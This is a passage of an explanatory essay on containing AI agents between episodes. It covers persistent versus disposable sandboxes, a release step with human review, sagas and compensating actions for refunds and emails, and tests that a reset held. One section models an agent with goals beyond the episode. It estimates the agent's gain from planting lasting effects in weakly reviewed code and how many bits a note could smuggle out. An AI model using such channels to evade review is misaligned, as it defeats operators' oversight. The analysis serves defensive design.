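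A running service, such as a website or a monitor, has to keep going after the episode ends, but it doesn't have to run on the agent's machine. The agent can hand over the code and settings, and the shop's staff can start the service in an account the agent can't reach. This doesn't work if the job is to keep watching something and respond with judgement, because then the agent itself has to keep running.

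Accumulated knowledge includes a customer's preferences, a codebase's conventions and a record of what earlier agents tried. It is useful only if it carries over to later episodes, and a strict reset erases all of it except what the operator exports as notes.

| Kind of work | What has to last | Is a small export enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | A few sentences or figures | Yes |
| Documents and code | The finished files | Yes |
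| Changes to records | The new values | Usually, as a list of proposed edits |
| Running services | A program that keeps running, and its data | For the code and settings, if someone else runs the service |
| Knowledge of a user or project | Whatever later work will need | In part, as notes |

Most coding work seems to fall into the first two kinds. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model sorted about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 by main purpose. Of these, 56 percent were for writing, fixing or testing code, 14 percent for planning changes or working out how a system behaves, and 13 percent for data analysis or prose. These sessions, 83 percent in all, would normally end in an answer, a document or code. The other 17 percent were for operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, so they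 are the most likely to leave something running.

This mapping is rough, since a session that builds a new program may also end with the program running. The share of sessions that operated software rose from 14 to 21 percent over the seven months. The study also leaves out use without a person at the keyboard, which would include scheduled agents. Anthropic calls such use a substantial share of activity. The 17 percent figure is therefore probably too low for agents in general.

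### Reversible work that lasts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports a much smaller number. It examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message. Anthropic's model Claude judged each call in its context. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Only 0.8 percent of all the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

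The other 99.2 percent can also leave effects behind. An edit to a program is reversible, but the programmer wants it to last. In the shop's case, the test server, the access token and the nightly job are reversible because the shop can delete them, but they stay until it does. Only the refund and the emails would probably count as irreversible. Some irreversible actions, such as deleting a temporary file that has no backup, leave nothing to clean up. An operator ending an episode needs to know which effects will remain if nobody acts, and the study didn't measure that.

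The 0.8 percent is uncertain even as a measure of reversibility. It covers one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, although they checked Claude's judgements against internal data where they could. They also couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests. Because they sampled individual calls, an agent that edits files 500 times counts 500 times as much as one that sends a single email and stops.

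Reversibility is also hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale, with 62.1 percent rated as read-only and 21.5 percent placed in the least reversible class. Sufi later reviewed 150 of these draft ratings and settled on a rating for 148, of which 75 matched the draft and 67 were less reversible. Sufi isn't an independent judge, and approved most of the new ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. Still, if two passes over the same tools differ this much, a model's classification of a single call could easily be wrong. The 21.5 percent is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8 percent because it counts available tools, including many that agents may seldom use.

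*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) has the broadest data, covering 177,436 publicly available tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something directly, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27 percent of use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show how often agents call a tool. The figures also count a tool that edits a file the same as one that moves money. The rise came mainly from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer. Operators who allow these tools will have the most difficulty listing the routes out of an episode.

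### From one call to a whole task

Even a rate of 0.8 percent adds up over a long task. If each call had the same independent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in a task of n calls would be

1 − 0.992ⁿ

which is about 55 percent for 100 calls. Real sessions are often shorter. *Agents for Everyone* (2026), an account of a workshop where data curators used Claude Code, counts 5,816 tool calls in 153 session files, or about 38 each. Anthropic's June study gives a similar figure, with about four prompts in a typical session and around ten actions after each. At 38 calls the formula gives 26 percent.

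Whether a call is irreversible depends on the agent's job, so irreversible calls are not independent of each other. Suppose 1,000 tasks of 100 calls each contain 800 irreversible calls, or 0.8 percent. If these fall at random, about 550 of the tasks contain at least one. If they all come from 20 customer-service tasks that send 40 emails each, only those 20 tasks do. Anthropic's study can't distinguish these cases, because it had no reliable way to group calls into sessions.

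The checkout repair included a refund and 12 emails. If it took 100 calls, including one for the refund and one for each email, 13 percent were irreversible, about 16 times the 0.8 percent average. An agent that only edits code in a sandbox may never make an irreversible call. The 0.8 percent and 55 percent figures are therefore poor guides to a particular deployment, and an operator would learn more by counting irreversible calls in its own logs.

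### The case for machines that last

The hosting company Fly.io argues that operators shouldn't destroy sandboxes at all. In *Code And Let Live* (January 2026), Kurt Mackey calls disposable sandboxes obsolete and writes that agents need computers, meaning machines with durable storage that don't vanish after a single job. Fly.io sells such machines, called Sprites, and Mackey admits he is trying to sell something.

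One of Mackey's complaints is that disposable sandboxes waste work. An agent has to rebuild the whole development environment for every code change, which no programmer would do on a laptop. Companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on ways to save and restore sandboxes, and he thinks a lasting machine makes them unnecessary.

He also objects to time limits. He guesses that 99 percent of sandboxed runs need less than 15 minutes, so providers design for short jobs. But he had an agent write the documentation for a Fly.io product by building and testing examples one at a time, and he says such work can exceed the limits.

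A machine that persists also lets an agent learn from a program in use. In Phoenix.new, a coding service that Chris McCord built on Fly.io, the agent can read the logs of the application it wrote, so it notices and investigates when a user triggers an error. Mackey uses a program that manages his children's devices. It runs on the machine where Claude built it, and he asks Claude to change it when he needs something different.

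His most important point for an operator is that people who can't trust a file to stay in the sandbox find workarounds. They set up storage buckets and databases outside it, or have the agent write "plan files" that carry its state into the next run. For the shop, such a bucket is worse than a leftover file, because destroying the sandbox doesn't remove it. If resets are strict and staff have no approved way to save work, they will create their own ways, which nobody has listed.

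The other complaints vary in strength. An image with the packages already installed avoids most of the rebuilding. Providers choose their time limits, and an operator can allow a two-day episode if the work needs it. The cases of Phoenix.new and the family's device manager are harder to answer, because in both the lasting service and the agent that maintains it belong together.

The market has moved toward Mackey's view. Fly.io's later essay *Everyone says computers now* reports that the whole industry converged on the idea within about six months, and that the hosting company Vercel made persistence its default in 2026. Fly.io claims to have started this trend, so it has an interest in describing one, but it has little reason to exaggerate its rivals' features.

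Making a machine persistent means giving up containment. Willison (2026), in *Fly’s new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*, is enthusiastic about the product and discloses that Fly.io sponsors some of his work. But he also explains that people want sandboxes so that an agent can run safely without asking for approval, because the worst outcome is a ruined sandbox that the user throws away.

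If a machine is never discarded, its 300th task starts with whatever the previous 299 left behind. Some features of Sprites make these leftovers even more persistent. A program set up as a service restarts after a crash or whenever the machine restarts, and a web request to the machine's address wakes it from sleep. Websites need these features, but if the checkout agent had set up its test orders as a service, they would have resumed after every restart.

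An operator can still reset a Sprite by restoring a saved copy of its disk, which takes about a second. Willison suggests doing this after running untrusted code. But the agent can save copies too, and the Sprite keeps the last five copies in a folder that its programs can read, so files from an earlier task may remain readable after a restore.

Whether saving setup time is worth the loss of containment depends on who uses the machine. Mackey's device manager has one owner and one purpose, so a boundary between tasks would give him little protection. The shop's agents handle customers' data and read text from strangers, so for them containment matters more.

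### A lasting agent with disposable machines

An operator can also keep the agent's history and throw away its machines. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service that does this. The harness runs apart from the sandbox, and a log connects the two. The log records every model call, tool call and result, and the harness can add to it but not rewrite it. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Anthropic's staff describe a sandbox that starts only when the agent needs to work with files or code. The operator can reconstruct the run from the log, whereas in older designs the run was lost with its container.

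This answers much of Mackey's objection, since one job can run for days across many sandboxes. Destroying each sandbox still removes its background processes and hidden files.

The agent's plans survive in the log, though, so the operator has to withhold the log from the next episode. Withholding one record is easier than searching the whole disk of a persistent machine. The shop can keep the log for the two hours of the checkout repair and start the tax job with an empty one.

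### When retained memory helps

Withholding the log is a loss if the next agent could have learned from it. Few available measurements address this question directly. The AgentRewind experiments tested notes only between attempts at the same task, and the report of faster document checking from Anthropic's customer is only a testimonial.

Interviews with programmers give some idea of the harm done when AI tools forget. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from others there. One developer described blocking a code change and getting a very similar one a month later, because the AI tool knew nothing about the first. Others said that AI tools miss local conventions in very large codebases, or copy outdated patterns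 in old ones. In the survey, however, 32 percent said they now saw the same kinds of mistake across changes less often than before AI tools, while 24 percent said more often. Forgetting may therefore do less harm than the interviews suggest.

Memory can also make an agent perform worse. Ding and colleagues describe how irrelevant notes can crowd out current evidence, and how old summaries can override it because the agent retrieves them more readily. A summary can lose the exact date or account number that a later action needs and still score well on tests of overall recall.

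Lessons that people write down go out of date too. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so the company's engineers added conversation resets to the harness. They now cite the need for these resets as an example of an assumption that may stop being true as models improve.

Memory is therefore most likely to help when it records specific facts that stay true and that somebody can check. A team can keep many such facts without letting any agent write them. Developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues rated improvements to the conditions for review, such as writing down unstated knowledge for AI tools, among the most helpful strategies. The shop could put such a guide in its starting image, so that every episode gets the same approved text.

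The user's knowledge also survives a reset. In Anthropic's June study, sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task verifiably succeeded 15 percent of the time, against 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. The researchers compared sessions of similar kind and value, but the result is still a correlation. It suggests a person who knows the subject can supply much of the context a fresh agent lacks.

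### The release step

Anything the operator wants to keep after the episode should leave through a single release step, where the operator checks it first. A good release step accepts only a narrow format, has someone other than the agent do the check, and holds the results until the episode's reward is final.

A reviewer can judge the finished result at the end of the episode instead of approving each action as the agent works, which people tend to stop doing. In Anthropic's February study, newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. People had some involvement in 87 percent of sampled calls on the simplest tasks, but in 67 percent on complex ones. Experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted the agent more often.

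Item 6, the proposed code change, could be a set of text edits to files in the checkout folder. A program would reject everything else, including edits to the list of packages, the deployment settings, the scheduled jobs and the tests. If the repair needs a new package, a developer can add it separately.

The same program then applies the edits to a clean copy of the code, in a new sandbox without credentials, and runs the shop's tests. If a developer approves the change after reading it, they merge it into the shop's code. GitHub already enforces part of this. According to a newsletter from the company TinyFish, GitHub's cloud agent can't by default merge its own change or mark it as ready, and automated jobs won't run on its changes without approval. An administrator can switch these protections off.

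The delay works like the door of the sealed room. The shop stops the agent at four, records its score from the tests and only then merges the change. Nothing the new code does afterwards can raise that score, so an agent that wants only a high score has no reason to hide anything in the code for later. If the developer's opinion counts towards the score, the developer should give it before the merge. The delay also keeps the checkout broken until the review is over. Only the format and the check, not the delay, can stop an agent with goals beyond the episode.

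Item 9 is the note that checkout faults usually come from the discount code. Ding and colleagues list six things to establish about any stored item:

- what permits it to influence an action
- who may use it, and for how long
- whether anyone can revise it
- where it came from
- whether the operator can roll back its effects
- whether it is evidence, a preference or an instruction

The shop can turn each of the agent's general rules into a record of one case, using a short form with fields for the faulty component, the type of fault, the code change that fixed it, the date and an expiry date. A developer can compare the record with the code change in a minute, and the shop releases the record only once the score is final.

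A narrow format also limits what an agent can smuggle out. Each character of free text can take about 95 values, or 6.6 bits, so a 300-character note can carry nearly 2,000 bits. A random 16-character password needs only about 105. If the agent instead picks one of 20 fault types and one of 50 components, it has 1,000 possible messages, or about 10 bits. It would need 11 notes to pass on the password, and a later agent would have to know how to read them. The other fields add little if the harness fills them in.

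The release step reduces the many routes out of the sandbox and the shop's accounts to two that somebody can inspect, if the reset and the revocations worked. The refund and the emails have already left by another route, unless the shop held them back too.

Of the two remaining routes, code is the wider one because it will run after the episode, with whatever access the shop's website has. A few lines in the checkout folder could send customers' details elsewhere or start the nightly job again, and no rule about file types would prevent it. The safety of releasing item 6 therefore depends mostly on how well the reviewer reads it.

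### The reviewer's workload

He and colleagues show how review can weaken under load. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged code changes per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, AI tools were writing about 90 percent of new changes. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

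| Share of code changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

Quality showed no sign of a sudden drop. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects. The measures are especially weak evidence about an episode's boundary, because developers reverse a change only when they notice a problem, and hidden leftovers go unnoticed. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so other companies may see a smaller shift.

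Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues described the same pressure. Since AI tools arrived, 47 percent said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19 percent said this happened less often. Authors who couldn't explain their own changes had become more common for 49 percent and less common for 26 percent. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their email, which the team discovered only after merging it. These are self-reports from one company, and only 9 percent of those invited took part, but they fit the records that He and colleagues analysed.

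AI reviewers haven't removed the pressure on human reviewers. Most respondents said that AI had made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used it had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, probably because a heavy load led them to use it. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent may also miss what the agent missed.

Weak review matters most if the agent wants its effects to last. In the earlier invented example, the agent gained 10 from a lasting effect and lost 1 by placing it, and the outside account was the best route left after a reset, with an expected gain of 5. Suppose a reviewer who writes comments catches a planted effect 80 percent of the time, and silent approvals and AI reviews never catch one. If 21 percent of changes get a commented review, the effect gets through with probability 1 − 0.21 × 0.8, or about 0.83. The expected gain is then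 10 × 0.83 − 1 = 7.3, so the release step is now the agent's best route. The agent would have nothing to gain from this route only if reviewers caught at least 90 percent of planted effects across all changes.

Thorough review takes a lot of people. The median respondent in the survey spent six to ten hours a week reviewing code. If a developer spends eight hours a week on review and each change takes, say, 20 minutes, they can review 24 changes a week. An operator that runs 1,000 episodes every weekday, each with one code change, would need about 208 developers.

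Few operators have that many, so they have to choose what their reviewers read. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. For the shop, a corrected spelling on a help page could go through after automatic checks, but a reviewer should read in full any change that touches payments, credentials, network access or scheduled jobs. Developers in the survey also favoured moving work to the author of a change. The agent could run the tests and answer an AI reviewer's comments before four o'clock, while it still has its sandbox.

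The operator can also limit how much code reaches the reviewers by running fewer episodes or by designing more of them to end in an answer or a completed form. A proposed change can expire if nobody reads it within a week. A long queue then delays the work, but unread changes don't go live.

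## Effects in other people's systems

The shop can put a code change through a release step because the change is still in its own systems when the episode ends. The $40 refund (item 7) and the emails to 12 customers (item 8) went out mid-afternoon, and by four o'clock the payment company, the customer's bank and several email providers had records of them. Suppose the agent also published its repaired discount code at three o'clock as a software package (item 10) on a public registry, where anyone can download it, because that was the quickest way to get it onto the test server.

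A reset replaces new data with old data, so it works only on systems the operator can write to. The shop can't overwrite a bank's ledger or wipe the laptop of a stranger who installed the package. It can ask them to act, but they can refuse.

### The output commit problem

Computer scientists ran into this limit decades before AI agents, while working on crash recovery. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) covers systems that save their state regularly and return to a saved state after a failure. When several programs exchange messages, restoring one can leave the system inconsistent. Suppose program A sends a message to program B, crashes, and returns to a state from before it sent the message. B now has a message that A has no record of sending. Rolling B back as well can fix this, but it may force other programs back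 too, sometimes all the way to the beginning.

The outside world can't roll back. A printer can't undo a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't take back money it has paid out. Elnozahy and colleagues therefore treat everything outside the system as a single extra program that never fails and never returns to an earlier state. Before the system sends anything outside, it has to be sure that it can recover the state from which it sends, whatever fails later. Researchers call this the output commit problem.

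Resetting without accounting for outside effects can make them worse. Suppose that at four o'clock the shop restores its order database to the two o'clock version. The payment company still has the refund on record, but the shop no longer does. The next agent finds a customer who paid twice, sees no refund and sends another $40.

Recovering from a crash requires a record of what the system sent, whereas the shop wants to discard the afternoon's changes. The shop can discard them and still keep a record by logging every outward action before it happens and storing the log where neither a reset nor an agent can change it. Incoming messages also need to be logged this way, because the sender may not be able to resend them.

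Rerunning the episode cannot replace the log. Some recovery systems restore an old snapshot and replay the same events to the program in the same order. This recreates the lost state only if the system recorded every event that could have turned out differently. Because a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways, an agent that restarts from 2:30 might email the same 12 customers again in new words, unless the harness has saved the model's replies and recorded which messages were already sent.

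### Actions that nobody can undo

A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or have no effect. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) sorts actions by whether a system needs to undo them and whether it can. Nobody needs to undo a write to a temporary file, and a database can undo a changed record if it logged the old value. Gray calls an action "real" if nothing can undo it, and his examples are operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane's wings. He illustrates the difference with Theseus, who could retrace his path out of the Labyrinth by following a ball of string but could not undo killing the Minotaur.

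Gray's rule is to put off real actions until the transaction commits, meaning it has succeeded and will stand. Until then, the system only records the actions it intends to take. Each action has a number, so if the system crashes partway through the list and restarts, it can discard duplicates.

After a transaction commits, only another transaction can change its result. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone corrects the mistake by paying the rest. Gray compares this to bookkeeping, where accountants correct a wrong entry by adding a new one and never alter the original. He calls the correction a compensating transaction. The broader term, compensating action, covers any new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it.

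Erasing a change can fail even inside a single database. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that restoring the old value is not enough if another transaction has already read the new one. The system then has to cancel that transaction and anything that relied on it, but it can't cancel a transaction that has committed. Similarly, a customer who learns from an email that her order failed may buy the lamp from another shop, and deleting the email from her inbox wouldn't cancel that purchase.

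### Sagas

A long-running database transaction ties up data that shorter ones are waiting for. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting it into a saga, a sequence of smaller transactions that can interleave with other transactions. The database guarantees that either all the steps finish or compensating transactions run to amend the ones that did.

Suppose the customer who seemed to have paid twice bought lamps. The agent's saga has three steps. T₁ refunds $40, T₂ tells a warehouse run by another company to cancel the second lamp, and T₃ emails the customer to confirm. Before T₃, the agent finds a message in which she says that she wanted two lamps. Compensating steps usually run in reverse order, so the full sequence is

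T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

where C₂ asks the warehouse to restore the order and C₁ asks the customer to pay the $40 again.

If everyone agrees, the customer ends up with two lamps and has paid for both. But her bank statement has four entries instead of two, and her order has lost its place in the queue. She may have spent the refund or may refuse to pay again. The warehouse could also have sold the last lamp in the meantime, because other people can see and use a saga's unfinished results.

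A compensating action should also allow for what others have done since. Suppose the agent mistakenly raises an order with a supplier from 50 lamps to 60, and a colleague then adds five, which makes 65. Subtracting ten gives the correct 55, while restoring the old value of 50 would also cancel the colleague's five. Subtraction can't compensate for an email, and Gray notes that although databases already used this technique with additions and subtractions, nobody knew how far it would generalise.

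He also suggests preparing the remedy at the time of the action. Each step returns the name and details of the transaction that would reverse it, and the system keeps these in a log that people can read. For the refund, the shop would store the payment company's reference number, the amount and the request it would send to get the money back. If no automatic remedy exists, the compensating step can send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". The shop revokes the agent's credentials at four, so the program that runs the compensating steps needs its own access to the payment company.

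### Five responses

An operator can block an outside action, simulate it, hold it until the episode ends, arrange with the other party to make it reversible, or compensate for it afterwards. These are the choices for the shop's three items.

| Response | Refund | Emails | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | An employee sends it | An employee writes to the customers | The agent copies the code to the test server directly |
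| Simulate | A fake payment service accepts it and no money moves | The messages go to a test inbox | A private imitation of the registry accepts the upload |
| Hold | The shop checks and sends it after four | The shop checks and sends them after four | The shop decides after four whether to publish |
| Arrange reversibility | The payment company agrees to cancel it on request for a day | The email service delays delivery and lets the shop cancel | The registry agrees to remove it on request |
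| Compensate | The shop asks for the money back | The shop sends a correction | The shop publishes a fixed version and a warning |

Blocking the package doesn't hinder the agent's work, because the agent never needed the public registry. The refund was part of the job, so blocking it would leave the job unfinished.

### What blocking costs

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested a program that blocks actions it rates as too hard to reverse. A person first lists, for each of the agent's tools, whether another tool can reverse its effect. An action scores up to 1 if it can be fully reversed, less if another action can only compensate for it, depending on what that fails to recover, and 0 if it is irreversible or affects an outside party. A plan gets the score of its least reversible step, and the program blocks any plan that scores below 0.8.

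The researchers tried this with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and company. Task success improved in only eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five did worse on retail tasks. The retail score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and POLAR stopped it from processing a return 150 times and an exchange 103 times. Customers had probably asked for many of those returns.

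Even the airline gains may have little to do with judging reversibility. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues let the program recognise only exact reversals. The airline's tools offer no exact reversals, so this version refused nearly every change. It improved success by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, a difference well within the margin of error. A weak agent probably makes many booking changes that it shouldn't, so refusing them raises its score. The scores also don't show how much harm the program prevented, since nobody judged whether each blocked action would have been harmful.

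Blocking suits an agent that only edits code, but it rules out any task whose purpose is an outside effect, such as paying a bill, booking a flight or answering a customer. An operator can also block selectively, for example by letting the agent send refunds of up to $50 but not publish anything. The operator must then decide in advance which effects the job needs.

### What simulating costs

In a simulation, the agent sends its refund to an imitation of the payment company's system, which responds as the real one might. Kang and colleagues mention ToolEmu, which imitates an agent's tools like this so that developers can look for dangerous behaviour before deploying the agent. The operator sees what the agent would have done, and nobody outside has to reverse anything.

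A simulated payment service doesn't issue real refunds, so simulation is useful for rehearsing a job but can't complete one that depends on an outside effect. The simulation can also be wrong. It might accept a refund that the real service would reject because the customer has closed her account, and the run would then not test how the agent handles a rejection.

The operator also has to keep the simulation from reaching the real service. If the shop replaces the payment company's address in one settings file but the agent finds the real address in another, a test payment will move real money. Blocking the sandbox's access to everything except the simulated services is safer than relying on settings or telling the agent that it is in a test.

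### Holding effects until the episode ends

Holding applies Gray's rule for real actions to an agent. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a whole task at a time, even if the task takes several turns. In the shop's case, it would work as follows.

1. The agent asks to send the refund. Cordon intercepts the request before it reaches the payment company.
2. Cordon puts the refund in an outbox, with its destination, its contents, the approval it needs and a record of the earlier results that led to it.
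3. The agent continues working. Its changes to files go into a separate copy of the workspace, which it can read but which nobody else sees yet.
4. At the end, Cordon checks the file changes and the outbox together against its rules, and asks a person for any approval it needs.
5. If everything passes, Cordon applies the file changes and sends the refund. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the refund.

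Checking the whole task can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single step. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and sends the summary to a team's chat channel. Each step is normal on its own. Cordon's records connect the message to the key, even if the key no longer appears verbatim in the summary.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, including ones that leaked secrets or deleted many files. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful step in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers wrote the workflows and Cordon's own rules define what counts as a violation. An attacker who studied those rules might get harmful steps past Cordon.

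| Mode | Average time per task, with waiting for approval | Model calls | Approval events |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.55 s | 162 | 0 |
| Cordon, approving every request | 31.35 s | 119 | 45 |
| Cordon, rejecting risky requests | 23.64 s | 125 | 36 |
| Cordon, some of each | 31.12 s | 127 | 40 |

Approving every request made tasks about 23 percent slower. Excluding time spent waiting for approval, all three Cordon modes were faster than no protection. The researchers attribute the savings to stopping risky runs early. That makes sense where Cordon rejected a request, but it is a weaker explanation for why the agent also needed fewer model calls when Cordon approved everything. On parts of two standard tests with no planned attacks, Cordon hardly changed the success rate, which went from 87.5 to 90 percent on one and stayed at 100 percent on the other.

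Cordon can't recall an effect after sending it. If it crashes just after sending a refund, it may have no record of whether the payment company received the request. Each request therefore has an idempotency key, a unique number that lets the receiver recognise a repeat and ignore it. Cordon resends a request only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't go through, and otherwise leaves the case for somebody to investigate. The customer's $40 refund may take longer as a result, but it won't be paid twice. Cordon also can't hold effects that bypass it, such as a plugin contacting another company directly, so it has to block such tools or record that they are outside its control.

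To enforce the episode boundary, the outbox can use the same release step as the code change, so the shop sends nothing until it has finalized the agent's score. This is the closest most operators can get to the sealed room.

Holding an action delays it. A refund proposed at 2:40 waits for at least 80 minutes, which the customer may never notice. Twelve emails that say "your payment failed, please try again" are more urgent, because some of the customers will shop elsewhere while the messages sit in the outbox. Holding also adds to the reviewers' work, although they can read one email template and a list of 12 names instead of 12 messages.

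### When the agent needs a reply

Some jobs can't hold all their outside actions until the end, because the next step depends on an outside party's reply. Gray gives the example of a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel. The airline treats its booking as complete as soon as it confirms the seats, long before the travel agent finishes arranging the trip. If the travel agent's software holds the flight booking until the whole trip is ready, the airline never confirms the seats and the travel agent doesn't know which nights to book at the hotel.

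The agent could guess the replies and continue. If each guess has a 90 percent chance of being right, three guesses will all be right about 73 percent of the time (0.9³), and ten will all be right about 35 percent of the time. When a guess is wrong, the agent has to redo everything that depended on it. Guessing doesn't work at all if the reply contains information the agent can't predict, such as which of two cards a customer used.

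A better option is to release such messages one at a time during the episode, after a quick check. If a trip needs six exchanges and a reviewer takes ten minutes over each, the checks add an hour. Early release also gives the agent back some of the influence that holding messages removed, because it can try to persuade someone outside to send a reply that improves its score. The operator could instead end the episode after each message and start another when the reply arrives. That keeps the boundary strict, but the agent has to receive its unfinished work through the release step every time.

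Holding therefore rules out live conversation, negotiation and most jobs that require several exchanges with another company. It works well for an agent that produces something and then sends it once.

### Arranging reversibility with the other party

For jobs that need replies, the operator can look for partners who agree in advance to undo an action, such as a hotel that offers free cancellation until six o'clock. A reservation that lapses unless the shop confirms it is even better, because it works like a lease. Both kinds of booking usually cost extra, for example through a higher room price.

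Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose extending existing arrangements into shared systems for reversing agents' actions. Banks can already void fraudulent payments, social media companies can take down posts, and US law lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges. A version for agents would need a way for operators to request a reversal and for someone to decide whether to grant it. For example, two people might let their agents trade on condition that the deal is cancelled if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other into breaking its rules. These proposals are untested, and some questions remain open.

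The other party has reasons to refuse to undo an agent's actions. A merchant finds it harder to predict demand if customers' agents can cancel orders at any time, and somebody has to pay for reviewing the requests. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could intervene where the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. They also discuss linking each agent to a person or company responsible for it, which would help a bank know whose request to trust. Some effects, such as an injury caused by a robot, cannot be undone.

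Easy reversal can also weaken the reason to supervise an agent. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 payments a month, and ten of them are mistakes that lose $40 each, or $400 in all. Checking every payment costs 20 cents per payment, or $200 a month, and catches eight of the ten mistakes. This prevents $320 in losses, so checking is worth the cost. If the bank starts reversing mistaken payments for free, the company saves nothing by checking and will probably stop. The bank then has ten mistakes to reverse each month instead of two.

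Chan and colleagues suggest dealing with this through insurance terms such as a deductible, a fixed amount that the customer pays on each claim. In the example, checking would catch eight mistakes. With a $25 deductible, those mistakes would cost the company $200, the same as the checks, so any higher deductible gives the company a reason to keep checking.

An agreement to reverse an action helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If a payment company accepts cancellations for 24 hours and a shop reads its logs on Fridays, the shop will find most of Monday's mistakes too late to cancel them. An operator who relies on such agreements also can't give the agent jobs that involve people who won't agree, or whom the operator can't identify in advance, such as everyone who might download a package.

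### Compensating afterwards

Compensation is the only response left once an effect has reached someone else's system and nobody has agreed to reverse it. Relying on it lets the agent do any job, with live replies and no waiting, but the people affected have to read a correction, return money or reinstall software because of somebody else's mistake.

The compensating action is also a new outside effect that can go wrong. If the shop sends its correction to all 5,000 customers instead of the 12 who received the first email, it creates a bigger problem than the one it was fixing. Someone who can trigger compensation could also misuse it, for instance by cancelling correct orders. A large or unusual correction deserves the same check as the original action.

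Software offers little help so far. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the lifecycle of an agent's stored state. SagaLLM, a system that Kang and colleagues describe, has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the job, then runs them in reverse order if a step fails. Writing them in advance is sensible because the agent still has the details it needs. But the undo steps that a model wrote for Sah and colleagues often failed even on an agent's own software, where no customer or bank could refuse the request.

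Ding and colleagues also argue that an operator should be able to trace each outside commitment to the stored state that authorised it. For the refund, that means recording who allowed it, which two charges the agent relied on and the payment company's reference number. Without these records, the shop may be unable to tell whether the refund was a mistake, let alone reverse it.

The package is the hardest of the three items to compensate for. Suppose six people download it each hour. Six people have a copy by four o'clock, and 108 do if the shop doesn't notice until nine the next morning. Asking the registry to remove the package stops new downloads but doesn't remove existing copies, and a fixed version reaches only people who update. Each person who installed the package has to remove it, and some may have built it into software that they passed on to others.

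The shop may not know who has copies of the package, so it should ask the registry to warn them and also publish its own notice, without waiting to find out exactly what went wrong. The notice should include the affected version, what it does and how to remove it. The shop can also make the remaining copies less harmful itself. For example, if the agent left an access token in the package, the shop can cancel the token, which makes it useless in every copy even if the people who have them never read the warning.

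## Checking that the boundary held

After the clean-up, the shop's program reports that it has destroyed the sandbox, cancelled the token and deleted the schedule. This report shows only that the program sent those commands, not that they worked. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents that run on a developer's own computer. They found that a task's ID can refer to a wrapper around a process instead of the process itself, so an agent can report that it has stopped a task while the process keeps running.

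Four checks look at the systems themselves instead of the report.

### Planting a marker

A marker is a harmless random string, long enough that it wouldn't turn up anywhere by chance.

1. During a test episode, a script writes a different marker to every place where an agent could leave something, such as a project file, a Git hook, the shared package cache and the memory store. It also starts a process that does nothing but has a marker in its name.
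2. The script searches for the markers, to confirm that the search can find them all.
3. The shop ends the episode with its usual clean-up.
4. The shop starts the next episode and repeats the search there, including the new agent's conversation and any storage it can read.

Each place has its own marker, so a match identifies the route. Step 2 guards against a faulty search. For example, a search that skips hidden folders would miss the Git hook even if the reset had failed.

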